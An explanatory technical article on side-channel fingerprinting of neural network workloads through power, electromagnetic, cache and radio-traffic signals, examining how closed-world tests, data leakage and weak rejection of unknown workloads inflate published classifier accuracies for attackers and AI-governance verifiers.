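# Closed-world assumptions in side-channel fingerprinting of neural network workloads

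## What is a side-channel fingerprint, and what does a closed-world test assume?

A side channel is a physical or system signal that unintentionally reveals what a computer is doing. Examples include power draw, electromagnetic emission, heat, the timing of network packets and the use of a processor's cache. Cryptographers have long worried about side channels because timing or power measurements can reveal a secret key, and researchers have since applied the same methods to neural networks. They record the signal while a neural network runs and pass the recording to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to label new ones. If the classifier can recognise the same job from a new recording, the signal works as a fingerprint of that job.

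A workload is the job a processor is running, such as training a particular model, answering users' prompts, or simulating the weather. A trace is one recording of a side channel over time. Many published classifiers use a trace to pick the workload from a fixed list, and were tested only on workloads from that list, which is known as a closed-world test. Interpreting their accuracy figures requires knowing where the traces came from and which workloads the classifier had to choose from.

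### Why a neural network leaves a trace

Chips compute by switching transistors, and every switch costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power,

P = αCV²f + P_static

where C is the capacitance of the logic, α the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. P_static is what the chip draws regardless of the work. The cost of one operation varies a great deal with the number format and with where the data sits. For one older generation of chips they cite a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules. A lot of cheap computation can therefore draw exactly as much power as a little expensive computation, so a single power reading identifies very little. The changes over time are more informative.

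A neural network produces such changes because its layers do different kinds of work. A convolution or a large matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads, while an activation function does very little and spends most of its time moving data. The graphics processing unit (GPU) that usually runs the network executes each step as a separate small program and waits for it to finish before starting the next. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. They could see with the naked eye that each kind of step had its own signal, with a sharp drop between steps while the GPU idled. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, not on the values of the numbers.

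Training leaves marks that inference does not. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only a forward pass through the layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the energy of inference on it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimizer update shows up as a brief dip in the current, probably because memory speed limits it.

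Large training runs also produce a slower rhythm in the power draw of the whole facility, which rises and falls about once a second as many GPUs compute together and then exchange results. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), inference has no such fixed rhythm, because serving systems reshuffle the batch of requests at every step.

Network traffic carries similar information when training is spread over many devices. In federated learning, phones or laptops train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) points out that an update for a model with θ parameters takes about 4θ bytes, and that the pause between updates lasts as long as the device needs to compute. The architecture thus affects both the volume and timing of the traffic.

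### From recording to label

In one of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, is training Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. A Rogowski coil, a loop clamped around the supply cables, picks up the magnetic field of the current. A digitiser reads the coil about ten million times a second for five seconds, so the raw trace contains about 50 million numbers.

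This kind of classifier needs inputs of a standard length, so researchers usually cut longer traces into windows. Here the five-second trace is itself the window. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the GPU's built-in counters once a second and cut each run into 30-second windows that start 15 seconds apart. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) needed 250 to 300 seconds of Wi-Fi traffic to capture enough of the communication pattern in federated learning. A window is of little use if it misses the event that identifies the workload, so Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each training trace held at least one complete optimizer update.

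The next step reduces the window to features, a short list of numbers that summarise it. Gargiulo and Kulp use 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the current. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, including the share of power in each of 14 frequency bands between 20 Hz and 8 MHz. The other eight describe how the strength of the signal varies from one two-millisecond frame to the next, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the window is quiet.

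A good reason to prefer patterns to levels is that different workloads can have similar average levels. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 GPU and compared their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved from memory, with that of training. In 101 of them it fell inside the training range, so even a precise measurement of the average would not have distinguished them from training.

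Finally, the 30 numbers go to the classifier, which here is a pair of random forests. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the labelled examples, that vote on the label. The first forest separates AI from non-AI work, and the second separates training from inference. For the Qwen3-14B trace, the correct result is "AI" and then "training". The pair can output only "training", "inference" or "non-AI".

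### Which model, which family, or what kind of work

The label may identify a particular model, a family of models or a kind of work, and these tasks differ considerably in difficulty. In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) ran a spy program on the same machine as the target network. The program could count the network's convolutions, activations and other operations by timing its own access to shared library code. Using 50 observations of each of 13 image-recognition networks, decision trees identified the exact network with an average accuracy of 90%. Average accuracy on the same observations was 99% when the task was to identify which of five families the network belonged to, where confusing two members of one family did not count as a mistake.

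*FLARE* and *FLINT* sort networks into broader families. *FLARE* separates convolutional networks, mostly used for images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. *FLINT* adds transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Other classifiers distinguish training, inference and other kinds of work, regardless of architecture.

Attackers mostly want to identify the model or its family. According to Maia and colleagues, they may want to copy a design that was expensive to find, avoid paying per query, or build a substitute on which to rehearse attacks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a malware author who learns the architecture of a neural virus scanner, trains a similar one, and refines the malware against it in private. This does not always require identifying the exact model, since attacks often carry over between similar networks.

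Data centres have more mundane reasons to take such measurements. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial compute providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and found that providers often already collect data on processor use and communication between machines to understand customers' workloads and optimise their services. Power use also swings enough during training that data-centre and grid operators treat the swings as an engineering problem.

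The remaining party is a verifier, who checks whether the operator of the chips is keeping to an agreement on AI, such as a limit on large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari reduce the verifier's task to deciding whether a GPU is being used for training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) distinguishes two methods. The verifier can fit a classifier to labelled examples of permitted and prohibited work, or compare new traces with recordings of the work the operator has declared. In either case, the operator may be trying to hide something, and an operator who knows which examples the classifier was trained on has good reason to run work that differs from them.

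### Closed and open worlds

The terms "closed world" and "open world" come from website fingerprinting, in which an observer uses the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to try to identify which site someone is visiting. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) defines the closed world as a setting in which the user visits only a fixed set of monitored sites. In the open world, the user may visit any site, and the observer must either name the monitored site or reject the visit as unmonitored.

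The same definitions apply to processors. In a closed-world test, every item belongs to a class that the classifier was trained on. An open-world test also includes unknown workloads, which the classifier should reject by answering "none of the known classes". *Var-CNN* (2018), a website fingerprinting paper, concedes that the closed world is unrealistic because it assumes the observer knows every site the user visits, but defends it as a measure of how well a classifier can tell sites apart. That seems fair, but it is a mistake to treat the measure as a forecast of performance in the field. For processors, that would mean assuming that the observer has a complete list of everything the machine might run.

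Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize three image networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. For each trace, it returns three probabilities that sum to one, and the largest decides the label. If the machine runs a fourth network, DenseNet121, the classifier might return 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, which gives the label "ResNet50". The label would be wrong whatever the probabilities were, because the classifier cannot output "DenseNet121" or "none of these". A better sensor or more traces of the three known networks would not fix this. A high probability does not show that the label is right, because classifiers of this type can assign unknown classes to a known one with high confidence, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes.

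If a classifier correctly identifies a share *a* of the traces from known models, and a share *u* of all traces comes from unknown models, its overall accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*). For example, if it is 98% accurate on known models and a quarter of the traces come from DenseNet121, an unknown model, its overall accuracy is 73.5%. In a closed-world test, *u* is zero, so the measured accuracy is 98%.

Machine-learning researchers call the remedy open set recognition. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) describes the task as classifying the seen classes accurately while also dealing with unseen ones. In the notation of *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), an ordinary classifier returns p(y|x), a distribution over the known classes y for an input x. An open-set classifier also returns a score for whether x belongs to any known class, and the user can reject inputs that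 score below a threshold. However, a threshold strict enough to reject traces of DenseNet121 may also reject some unusual traces of ResNet50.

Another approach is to add a class for everything else. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) trains on a sample of unmonitored websites as an extra class, and *FLINT* has a category called "Others" for background traffic and unseen workloads. If the "other" examples in the test come from the same websites or workloads as those in training, "other" is just another known class and the test is still closed-world.

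A test on held-out models is also closed-world if every held-out model fits a known label. Gargiulo and Kulp kept every trace of certain language models out of training and then tested on those models. The models were new to the classifier, but the labels "training" and "inference" were not, so a correct answer was always available. Similarly, DenseNet121 running inference is an unknown workload for the classifier with three networks on its list, but it is just another case of inference for a classifier that separates inference from training. A good result on held-out models is evidence that a known label extends to new members of its class, but not evidence about how the classifier handles work for which it has no correct label.

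### Counting the errors

Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, hides the difference between a missed target and a false alarm. Suppose a verifier's classifier examines 1,000 windows, of which 100 are training (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other work | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of true targets that the classifier flags, here 90/100 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, 45/900 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, 90/135 or about 67%, so one alarm in three is false. Accuracy is much higher at 94.5%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

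F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.77 for training and 0.97 for "other work". Macro F1 is the average of the class scores, here 0.87. It counts every class equally, which guards against rewarding a classifier that does well only on the most common class. Of Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 ordinary traces, 510 were training, so always answering "training" would have given an accuracy of 55% but a macro F1 of only 0.24. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 97% and a macro F1 of 0.955.

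When there are several targets, recall can be measured in two ways. *Var-CNN* reports both a two-class and a multi-class true-positive rate. A monitored visit counts as a success in the multi-class rate only if the classifier identifies the correct site.

Rahman and Tajdari follow good practice by reporting recall (98.9%), precision (97.4%) and the false-positive rate (3.1%) together. Precision depends not only on recall and the false-positive rate but also on the base rate, the share of targets among everything observed, and about 62% of their runs were training runs.

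An unknown workload can add to either kind of error in the table. The classifier can flag an unfamiliar physics simulation as training, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag an unfamiliar training method, which is a miss. A closed-world test includes no unknown workloads, so its recall and false-positive rate apply only to the workloads on the list.

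## What have the published accuracies measured?

Most closed-world studies of neural networks before 2025 covered image-recognition networks, and many reported accuracies above 90%. They used very different signals, lists of classes and ways of dividing the data, so 100% in one study can be less impressive than 83% in another.

### Signals and scores

Some of the signals nearly identify the network by themselves. A network's architecture fixes the eight operation counts that Hong and colleagues obtained through the cache. VGG19 has 16 convolutions, for example, and ResNet50 has 53. The counts for ResNet50 were off by only two or three out of 173, so telling 13 networks apart was close to looking them up in a table. They report an accuracy of 100%, which is the score of their best decision tree. The average was 90% in five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once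 as the test set.

*EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) used even richer data from nvprof, an NVIDIA tool that lists the operations a GPU performs and the time it spends on each. The candidates were all 36 image networks in one release of the vision library of PyTorch, a popular neural network framework. A random forest identified every test profile correctly, and three of the 473 features were enough. Nvprof normally requires administrator rights, which an attacker has if the model runs, with its code hidden, on the attacker's own machine.

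Power readings are less revealing. *Deep Neural Exposure* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2021) read a desktop GPU's built-in power sensors 100 times a second while ten networks classified images. A random forest picked the right network 83% of the time when the images were varied, and 74% when they showed only cats and dogs. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) placed an electromagnetic probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI outside data centres. The classifier reached 99% accuracy on 15 networks. The researchers were not surprised, because they could already see the differences in pattern and running time by eye.

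In *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services*, Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023) recorded only the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users can read. A neural network normally keeps the processor so busy that the frequency climbs to its maximum and stays there, whichever network is running. To distinguish the networks, Malan and colleagues sent queries separated by pauses of 5 to 100 milliseconds. A small network finishes sooner and leaves the processor idle for more of the time, so the frequency rises less.

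The largest of these older datasets comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released one-minute windows of seven GPU readings, including memory use, temperature and power, recorded while networks were training. Many of the 26 classes are closely related, including nine versions of the image network U-Net. The best baseline, a random forest, reached 93.02% accuracy on windows from the middle of each recording. No baseline exceeded 83.17% on the opening minute. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

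The table sets these results beside a newer one. The chance level is one divided by the number of classes.

| Study | Signal | Classes | Training and test data | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 2018 | Cache timing | 13 image networks | 650 observations, five-fold cross-validation | 90% average, 100% best tree | 7.7% |
| Arefin and Serwadda, 2021 | GPU power sensors | 10 image networks | 70/30 split | 82.8% | 10% |
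| Arefin and Serwadda, 2021 | GPU power sensors | 32 variants of 7 networks | Every variant in both training and test | 64.2% | 3.1% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | Seven GPU readings | 26 networks in training | 80/20 split of over 17,000 series | 93.0% | 3.8% |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2023 | GPU profiler | 36 image networks | 38 profiles per network for training, 12 for testing | 100% | 2.8% |
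| Malan and colleagues, 2023 | CPU clock frequency | 12 image networks | 50 repeats of each load test, a separate classifier for each processor | 98.7% and 92.4% on two processors | 8.3% |
| Horváth and colleagues, 2024 | Electromagnetic emission | 15 image networks | Separate copies of each network, with different weights, for testing | 99% | 6.7% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026 | Supply current | 3 kinds of work | Five-fold cross-validation, all traces of a model in the same fold | 97% | 33% |

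The accuracy Arefin and Serwadda reported depended heavily on the list of candidate networks. The sensors and GPU were the same in both rows, but accuracy dropped from 83% to 64% when the classifier had to choose among 32 networks, many of them minor variations on one design.

Since 2025 researchers have added new signals and moved to larger models. In *Energon* (2025), a classifier that used GPU power and heat identified a transformer's family with an average accuracy above 89%, and design settings such as the number of layers with 100% accuracy. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how to fingerprint language models on NVIDIA's GH200 by exploiting the hardware that moves memory pages between the CPU and the GPU. The method works even across the partitions that are supposed to isolate the GPU's users from one another.

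Papers that introduce a new signal sometimes still test it on older networks. The attack program in *Memory DisOrder* (2026) repeatedly runs a short test on an Apple M3 GPU and counts how often the chip carries out memory operations out of order. The counts form a different bell curve for each network that shares the GPU. The paper tested five familiar image networks, the newest of which dates from 2019.

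*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks a claim about a model's size against the GPU's performance counters, without using a list of models. If a provider claims that a model has at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that would fit the same counter readings, and accepts the claim if it finds none. The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests with claimed sizes of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true one. The resulting error rates are not comparable with the accuracies above, because checking a size claim is a narrower task than identifying a model.

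### How new was the test material?

The next table lists the ways test items can differ from the training data, for a classifier trained on ResNet50 and its smaller relative ResNet18. The first five grades of difference concern the workload and run roughly from mild to severe. A new device or day changes the measurement conditions and can occur together with any of the others.

| What is new | Example | Studies that tested it |
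|---|---|---|
| A run of a known model | ResNet50, recorded again | Hong and colleagues; Arefin and Serwadda; O'Brien Weiss and colleagues; Malan and colleagues; at most, Tang and colleagues |
| A configuration of a known model | ResNet50 with different weights | Horváth and colleagues; O'Brien Weiss and colleagues |
| A model in a known family | ResNet101 | Arefin and Serwadda; Gargiulo and Kulp |
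| A family | DenseNet121 | None of those above |
| A kind of work | A physics simulation | None of those above |
| A device or day | ResNet50 on another GPU | O'Brien Weiss and colleagues |

Most of the headline accuracies belong in the first row. Horváth and colleagues went one step further by making eight copies of each network with different random weights, using five for training and validation, and testing on the other three. But they found that the weights barely affect the electromagnetic trace, so the test was probably not much harder than one on new runs. They used the same Jetson Nano throughout.

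Unusually, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested one list of architectures at several grades. On new runs, a logistic regression with 230 features was right at least 98% of the time. When the same 36 architectures were trained on a different image collection, with ten output categories instead of 1,000, its accuracy fell to 55.5%, while a random forest, a more complex classifier, stayed at 100%. Using only 25 features, the random forest also stayed at 100% on networks from which the researchers had pruned half the connections, but PyTorch does not skip pruned connections, so the GPU did much the same work as before.

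Changing the GPU reduced accuracy far more. The same kind of random forest, trained on profiles from a Quadro RTX 8000, identified only 42% of the networks on a Tesla T4, and 44% when trained on the T4 and tested on the Quadro. The best classifier reached 72% and 75%, respectively. Every score on the retrained networks, the pruned networks and the second GPU is a multiple of 1/36, so each of these tests probably had one profile per architecture, and a single mistake would lower the score by almost three percentage points. That is too coarse to distinguish 97% from 100%, but sampling error does not explain the drop to 42%.

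Malan and colleagues avoided the hardware problem by training a separate classifier for each processor and for each software policy that sets its frequency. Their two accuracies are for separate attacks, each by someone who owns a copy of the victim's device.

Only two studies in the table tested classifiers on new models. Arefin and Serwadda trained a classifier on seven core networks and used it to identify which one each variant came from. Its accuracy was about 42%, against 14% by chance. Even this may overstate its accuracy on new models, because the list of 32 variants includes the seven core networks. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reached 97% on models absent from its training data, but it had only three broad labels to choose from. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 99% on the Jetson Nano, because both the novelty of the models and the labels differ.

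### Leakage between training and test data

A test can also contain less novelty than it appears to because of leakage, which means that the training data hold information about the test items that the classifier would not have in real use. Leakage is easy to introduce with side channels because one run of a model can supply many nearly identical items for both training and testing.

Suppose a researcher cuts a two-minute run into 30-second windows that start 15 seconds apart. This gives seven windows, each of which shares half its readings with the next. If the researcher then randomly assigns 80% of windows to training and 20% to testing, a test window from the middle of the run has about a 96% chance of overlapping at least one training window. The classifier can label it correctly by recognising that run, without having learned anything general about the model being fingerprinted.

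O'Brien Weiss and colleagues trained a random forest using only clock speeds, temperature and power. It scored 100% on the profiles it had trained on, but 60% on new ones. If the test set had consisted of near-copies of the training profiles, the measured accuracy would have been much closer to 100%.

This question is serious for the MIT data. The 3,430 labelled jobs yielded more than 17,000 GPU series, because one job can use many GPUs, and each series carries the label of its job. Tang and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the series from a job on the same side of the 80/20 split. The sizes of the datasets suggest that they did not. In each of the seven datasets, the test set is exactly a fifth of the series, rounded up (3,648 of 18,238 in the first). Jobs contribute different numbers of series, so a split by whole jobs would rarely produce exactly that size in one dataset, let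 alone in all seven.

If Tang and colleagues did assign series at random, a test series from a job with four GPUs would have at least one other series from the same job in the training set more than 99% of the time. These series would be very similar, because GPUs that train a network together usually do much the same work at the same moment. Part of the 93.02% may therefore reflect recognition of individual jobs, but how large a part cannot be calculated from the published figures. Repeating the baselines with all series from each job in the same set would test this. The challenge files hold only readings and labels, so the test would require the underlying logs, which are also public.

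A classifier may also learn differences between recording sessions rather than between architectures. Arefin and Serwadda restarted their measuring software after each network and seem to have recorded each network in one session per set of images. They then split the readings for individual images 70/30 between training and test. If the GPU was warmer during one network's session, its power draw would differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the architecture, and the classifier could use that difference in both training and test. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the design doesn't exclude it. Recording every network in several sessions and testing on a session left out of training would rule it out.

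Researchers' choices can also leak information. Tang and colleagues stopped training their recurrent networks when accuracy on the validation data no longer improved, then reported the best accuracy on those same data. Picking the maximum of many noisy scores gives a result that is slightly too high. The same bias applies to Hong and colleagues' 100%.

The general remedy is to split the data by whatever the classifier should generalise over. Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole models, and Horváth and colleagues held out whole copies of each network. Gargiulo and Kulp also reloaded the model for each of the ten runs per configuration, so that leftover state from earlier work would not affect the traces.

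### The case for closed-world tests

Closed-world tests are still a sensible way to find out whether a signal carries any information. Before Malan and colleagues introduced pauses between queries, the frequency traces of a very small network and a much larger one overlapped. With the pauses, a classifier could tell 12 networks apart almost perfectly, which is enough to establish that clock frequency leaks the architecture. Even Arefin and Serwadda's 64% accuracy is about 20 times the chance level, and a company that wants to keep its design secret should not be reassured that the classifier is wrong 36% of the time.

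A fixed list also lets researchers compare methods. Tang and colleagues published their training and test sets for this purpose, and found that a random forest using 28 summary statistics did about as well as recurrent networks using the whole series. Leakage would weaken such a comparison too, because it favours methods that memorise well.

The most interesting defence of the closed-world assumption is that an attacker may really know the candidate architectures. Designing a new architecture is expensive, so developers often take a published one and retrain only part of it on their own data. Arefin and Serwadda, Malan and colleagues, and O'Brien Weiss and colleagues all rely on some version of this argument. Horváth and colleagues add that small devices can run only fairly efficient networks, which shortens the list of candidates. Adding to the list can also be quick. In *EZClone*, most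 of the classifiers needed only one profile per architecture, which took about 45 seconds to record.

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks that use physical side channels and found that every method for recovering an architecture, including those that work layer by layer, assumed a common configuration. They consider this reasonable in most cases, but show how it can fail. Attackers usually assume that convolutional filters are square. On the chip the reviewers tested, a 1×4 filter produced a trace very similar to that of a 2×2 filter, so an attacker who considered only square filters could easily choose the wrong one. The timing differed slightly, so an attacker who had also considered the 1×4 filter could have identified it.

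The argument from popular architectures seems fairly strong for an attacker in 2021 who wants to copy an image classifier, and weaker for other purposes. Lists of architectures go out of date quickly. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues note that PyTorch's vision library had gained new architectures since they began their work, and Horváth and colleagues state that their attack does not work on an architecture outside the list. An attacker can accept this limit and look for a victim who uses a standard network, but a verifier has to deal with whatever the operator runs.

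## Why do classifiers give confident answers about workloads they have never seen?

A label's probability reflects how much better one known class fits than the others. An unknown workload can fit one class badly and the rest even worse, and still get a high probability for that class.

### Boundaries with no outer edge

Suppose a classifier separates two image networks using only the time one inference takes. In the training traces, MobileNetV2 takes about 10 milliseconds and ResNet50 about 20 (the numbers are invented). Training puts a boundary near 15 milliseconds. That boundary is enough to tell the two networks apart, so training sets no upper limit for the ResNet50 label. The classifier therefore labels an unfamiliar network that takes 60 milliseconds "ResNet50".

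It also gets a very high probability. Most neural network classifiers compute a score z for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 8, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.997, even if the trace belongs to none of the three classes. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −10 and −11 also give 0.997. In the example with two networks, suppose the difference between the scores grows by one for every millisecond beyond the boundary. The classifier then gives ResNet50 a probability of 0.993 for a typical ResNet50 trace at 20 milliseconds, and an even higher probability, which rounds to 1, for the unfamiliar network's trace at 60 milliseconds.

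The votes in a random forest have the same fault. Each tree compares features with thresholds that training places between examples of different classes. In a forest of 500 trees, every threshold would fall between 10 and 20 milliseconds, so all 500 trees would classify the 60-millisecond trace as ResNet50. The trees disagree only about traces that lie between the two known networks.

Low confidence therefore mainly means that a trace lies near a boundary between known classes. Some unknown workloads fall near these boundaries, and a classifier can reject them because its confidence is low. Real classifiers use many features and curved boundaries, so they need not be confident about every trace far from their training data, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent such confidence.

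The problem can arise even when a method doesn't compute probabilities. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, studied 596 implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The implementations behave in 22 distinct ways, and the usual method identifies an implementation's behaviour by sending it sequences of messages chosen to distinguish the known behaviours. When Kruger and colleagues removed one behaviour from the reference list, the method still matched every implementation to one of the remaining behaviours, so it mislabelled every implementation of the missing one. With half of the list missing, it misclassified 45.9% of implementations and left only 2.2% unmatched. Because the messages are chosen to distinguish known behaviours, they may not test for the way a new one differs.

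To fix this, they tested each match further and learned a new model of the device when a test failed. This reduced misclassifications to 0.7% but took about 3.5 million interactions with the devices. An observer who has only a recording of a GPU's power draw cannot run such tests.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues put the problem in formal terms in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They use "open space" for the part of the feature space that lies far from any training example, and measure how much of it a classifier assigns to a known class. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier gives that label and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is

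R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where O is the open space and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. The risk is the share of a class's territory that lies in open space.

Suppose the ResNet50 training traces took between 18 and 22 milliseconds, S runs from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and anything outside the range of the training traces counts as open space. The classifier above labels everything over 15 milliseconds "ResNet50". Of those 85 milliseconds, 81 contain no training data, so the open-space risk is 95%. A classifier that accepts only 17 to 23 milliseconds has an open-space risk of 33%, but it will reject a ResNet50 run that a busy machine has slowed to 25 milliseconds.

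Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of the open-space risk and the error on the training data. The weight is a matter of judgement, because examples of known classes contain no information about how common unknown workloads are or where they lie in the feature space.

More features make the problem worse. If the region a classifier assigns to a class is only twice as wide as the class's data along each of 30 features, the data occupy about a billionth of that region's volume, so almost all of the region is open space even for a fairly cautious classifier.

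### A confidence threshold put to the test

The simplest remedy is to reject any trace whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Shuvo and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with FLINT, their classifier for neural network families in federated learning. Each device sends its updates over a 5G network, which encrypts them, but the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that assign each device its transmission slots. Anyone nearby with a suitable radio receiver can decode these messages and see when a device sends or receives data, and how much.

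The messages identify devices by temporary numbers that change when a device reconnects. FLINT uses timing to group these numbers by device, and in a 613-second recording it correctly assigned eight of them to three devices. It then estimates the records the receiver missed and splits each device's activity into 300-second windows. Three separate models analyze each window. One uses the distribution of activity over different time scales, another uses the rhythm of the training rounds, and the third uses how successive rounds change. A logistic regression combines their probabilities.

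On windows from known families, FLINT achieved a macro F1 of 0.930. The F1 was 0.978 for recurrent networks, 0.918 for transformers and 0.895 for convolutional networks, and most mistakes were between the last two. Simpler statistics modelled on those in *FLARE* reached 0.834 on the same task. Even FLINT's closed-world score may be somewhat too high, because Shuvo and colleagues treat each window as an independent observation and do not mention keeping windows from the same training session together in cross-validation.

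The open-world test included windows of background traffic and unseen model variants, which the classifier was supposed to reject. The rejection threshold was set on a separate set of known-family windows so that about 90% of them would pass. The classifier rejected only 11.1% of the unknown windows and assigned the other 88.9% to a known family.

A threshold that keeps 90% of known windows rejects the other 10%, so FLINT rejected known windows almost as often as unknown ones. If 100 of 1,000 windows were unknown, the classifier would reject about 90 known windows and 11 unknown ones. Only 11% of the rejected windows would be unknown, compared with 10% if windows were picked at random. Among the accepted windows, 9.9% would still be unknown.

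The 11.1% figure is uncertain because Shuvo and colleagues do not report how many unknown windows they tested, and one rejection in nine would give the same percentage. They also do not separate background traffic from unseen model variants. If some of those variants were new convolutional networks, "convolutional" would be a correct answer. Still, there is no sign that the threshold did anything useful. A stricter threshold would reject more unknown windows, but it would probably reject nearly as many known ones too.

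Confidence was also unreliable when padding disguised a known workload. In a test of this possible defence, devices training convolutional networks padded each update to a fixed size of 5 megabytes. FLINT rejected a third of the windows from these devices and mislabelled the rest.

### Other ways to reject a trace

Adding an "other" class can supply some of the missing boundaries. In the example with two networks, putting a 30-millisecond network in that class would create a boundary near 25 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond network would correctly get the label "other". But an unknown network that takes 14 milliseconds would still get the label "MobileNetV2". The method needs background examples on every relevant side of the known classes, and it fails where the sample has gaps. Some researchers fill the gaps with artificial examples, which helps only if the real unknown workloads resemble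 them.

Another approach is to store a template for each known class, such as the average of its training traces in some feature space. The classifier picks the template nearest to a new trace and rejects the trace if even that template is too far away, so each class covers a bounded region. The method needs a distance measure that stays small when the same workload runs under different conditions and becomes large when the workload changes. It also needs a threshold, and one threshold may not suit every class.

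*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system that sends eight questions to an application and identifies the language model behind it from the text of the replies, rather than from a side channel. A neural network turns the replies into a list of 384 numbers, called a signature. Training pushes signatures from the same language model together, even when the application's instructions or settings differ, and pushes those from different models apart. The user can add a new language model by storing its signature in a database, without retraining the neural network.

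This flexibility reduces accuracy. An ordinary classifier identified 42 language models with 95% accuracy, while the version with signatures reached 91%. When Pasquini and colleagues left a language model out of training and only added its signature to the database, accuracy on that model averaged 81%. They call the version with signatures "open-set" because the database can grow, but all of these tests were closed-world in the sense used here, since every language model had an entry in the database.

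They also tested language models that had no entry in the database. A single threshold on the distance to the nearest signature was unreliable because typical distances varied from one language model to another. They replaced it with a random forest that used six statistics of the distances to all the stored signatures, including their average and spread. On ten new language models, tested both with and without their signatures in the database, the random forest correctly identified whether a language model had an entry 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far better than FLINT's threshold, but the system can choose its questions and read whole replies, which contain much more information than the timing of radio traffic.

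OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adjusts a classifier's scores using distances. For each class, it averages the score patterns of correctly classified training examples and fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average. It then lowers a new trace's score for a class according to how extreme the trace's distance is, and transfers the difference to an "unknown" class. Suppose a trace scores 8, 2 and 1 for three classes, and its distance from the first class's average exceeds 90% of the fitted distribution for that class. In the simplest version, OpenMax moves 90% of the top score, or 7.2, to "unknown". The known classes now score 0.8, 2 and 1, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.991.

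DOC, a related method for classifying documents, replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class and rejects an input if every answer is no. It passes each score z through the function 1/(1 + exp(−z)), whose output depends on the level of the score. A score of 8 gives 0.9997 and a score of −4 gives 0.018, so DOC would reject the scores of −4, −10 and −11, to which softmax gave the same probabilities as 8, 2 and 1. However, each decision may still have a boundary on only one side, so the network at 60 milliseconds could still get a confident yes.

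OpenMax and DOC both depend on the features the neural network has learned. Training favors features that separate the known classes and does nothing to preserve others. If running time is enough to distinguish MobileNetV2 from ResNet50, the network may discard a difference in rhythm that would have distinguished ResNet50 from a third architecture with the same running time. OpenMax computes its distances from the learned features, so it cannot recover a difference the network has discarded. Distances between learned templates have the same weakness.

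A one-class model is trained on examples of a single class, so it needs no examples of anything else. A common type is the isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a trace from the rest. Unusual traces need fewer splits. Kimpson fits an isolation forest to declared work only. The method can miss an unknown workload that looks like permitted work, and it raises false alarms when permitted work changes for harmless reasons or when the training examples cover too little of its normal variation.

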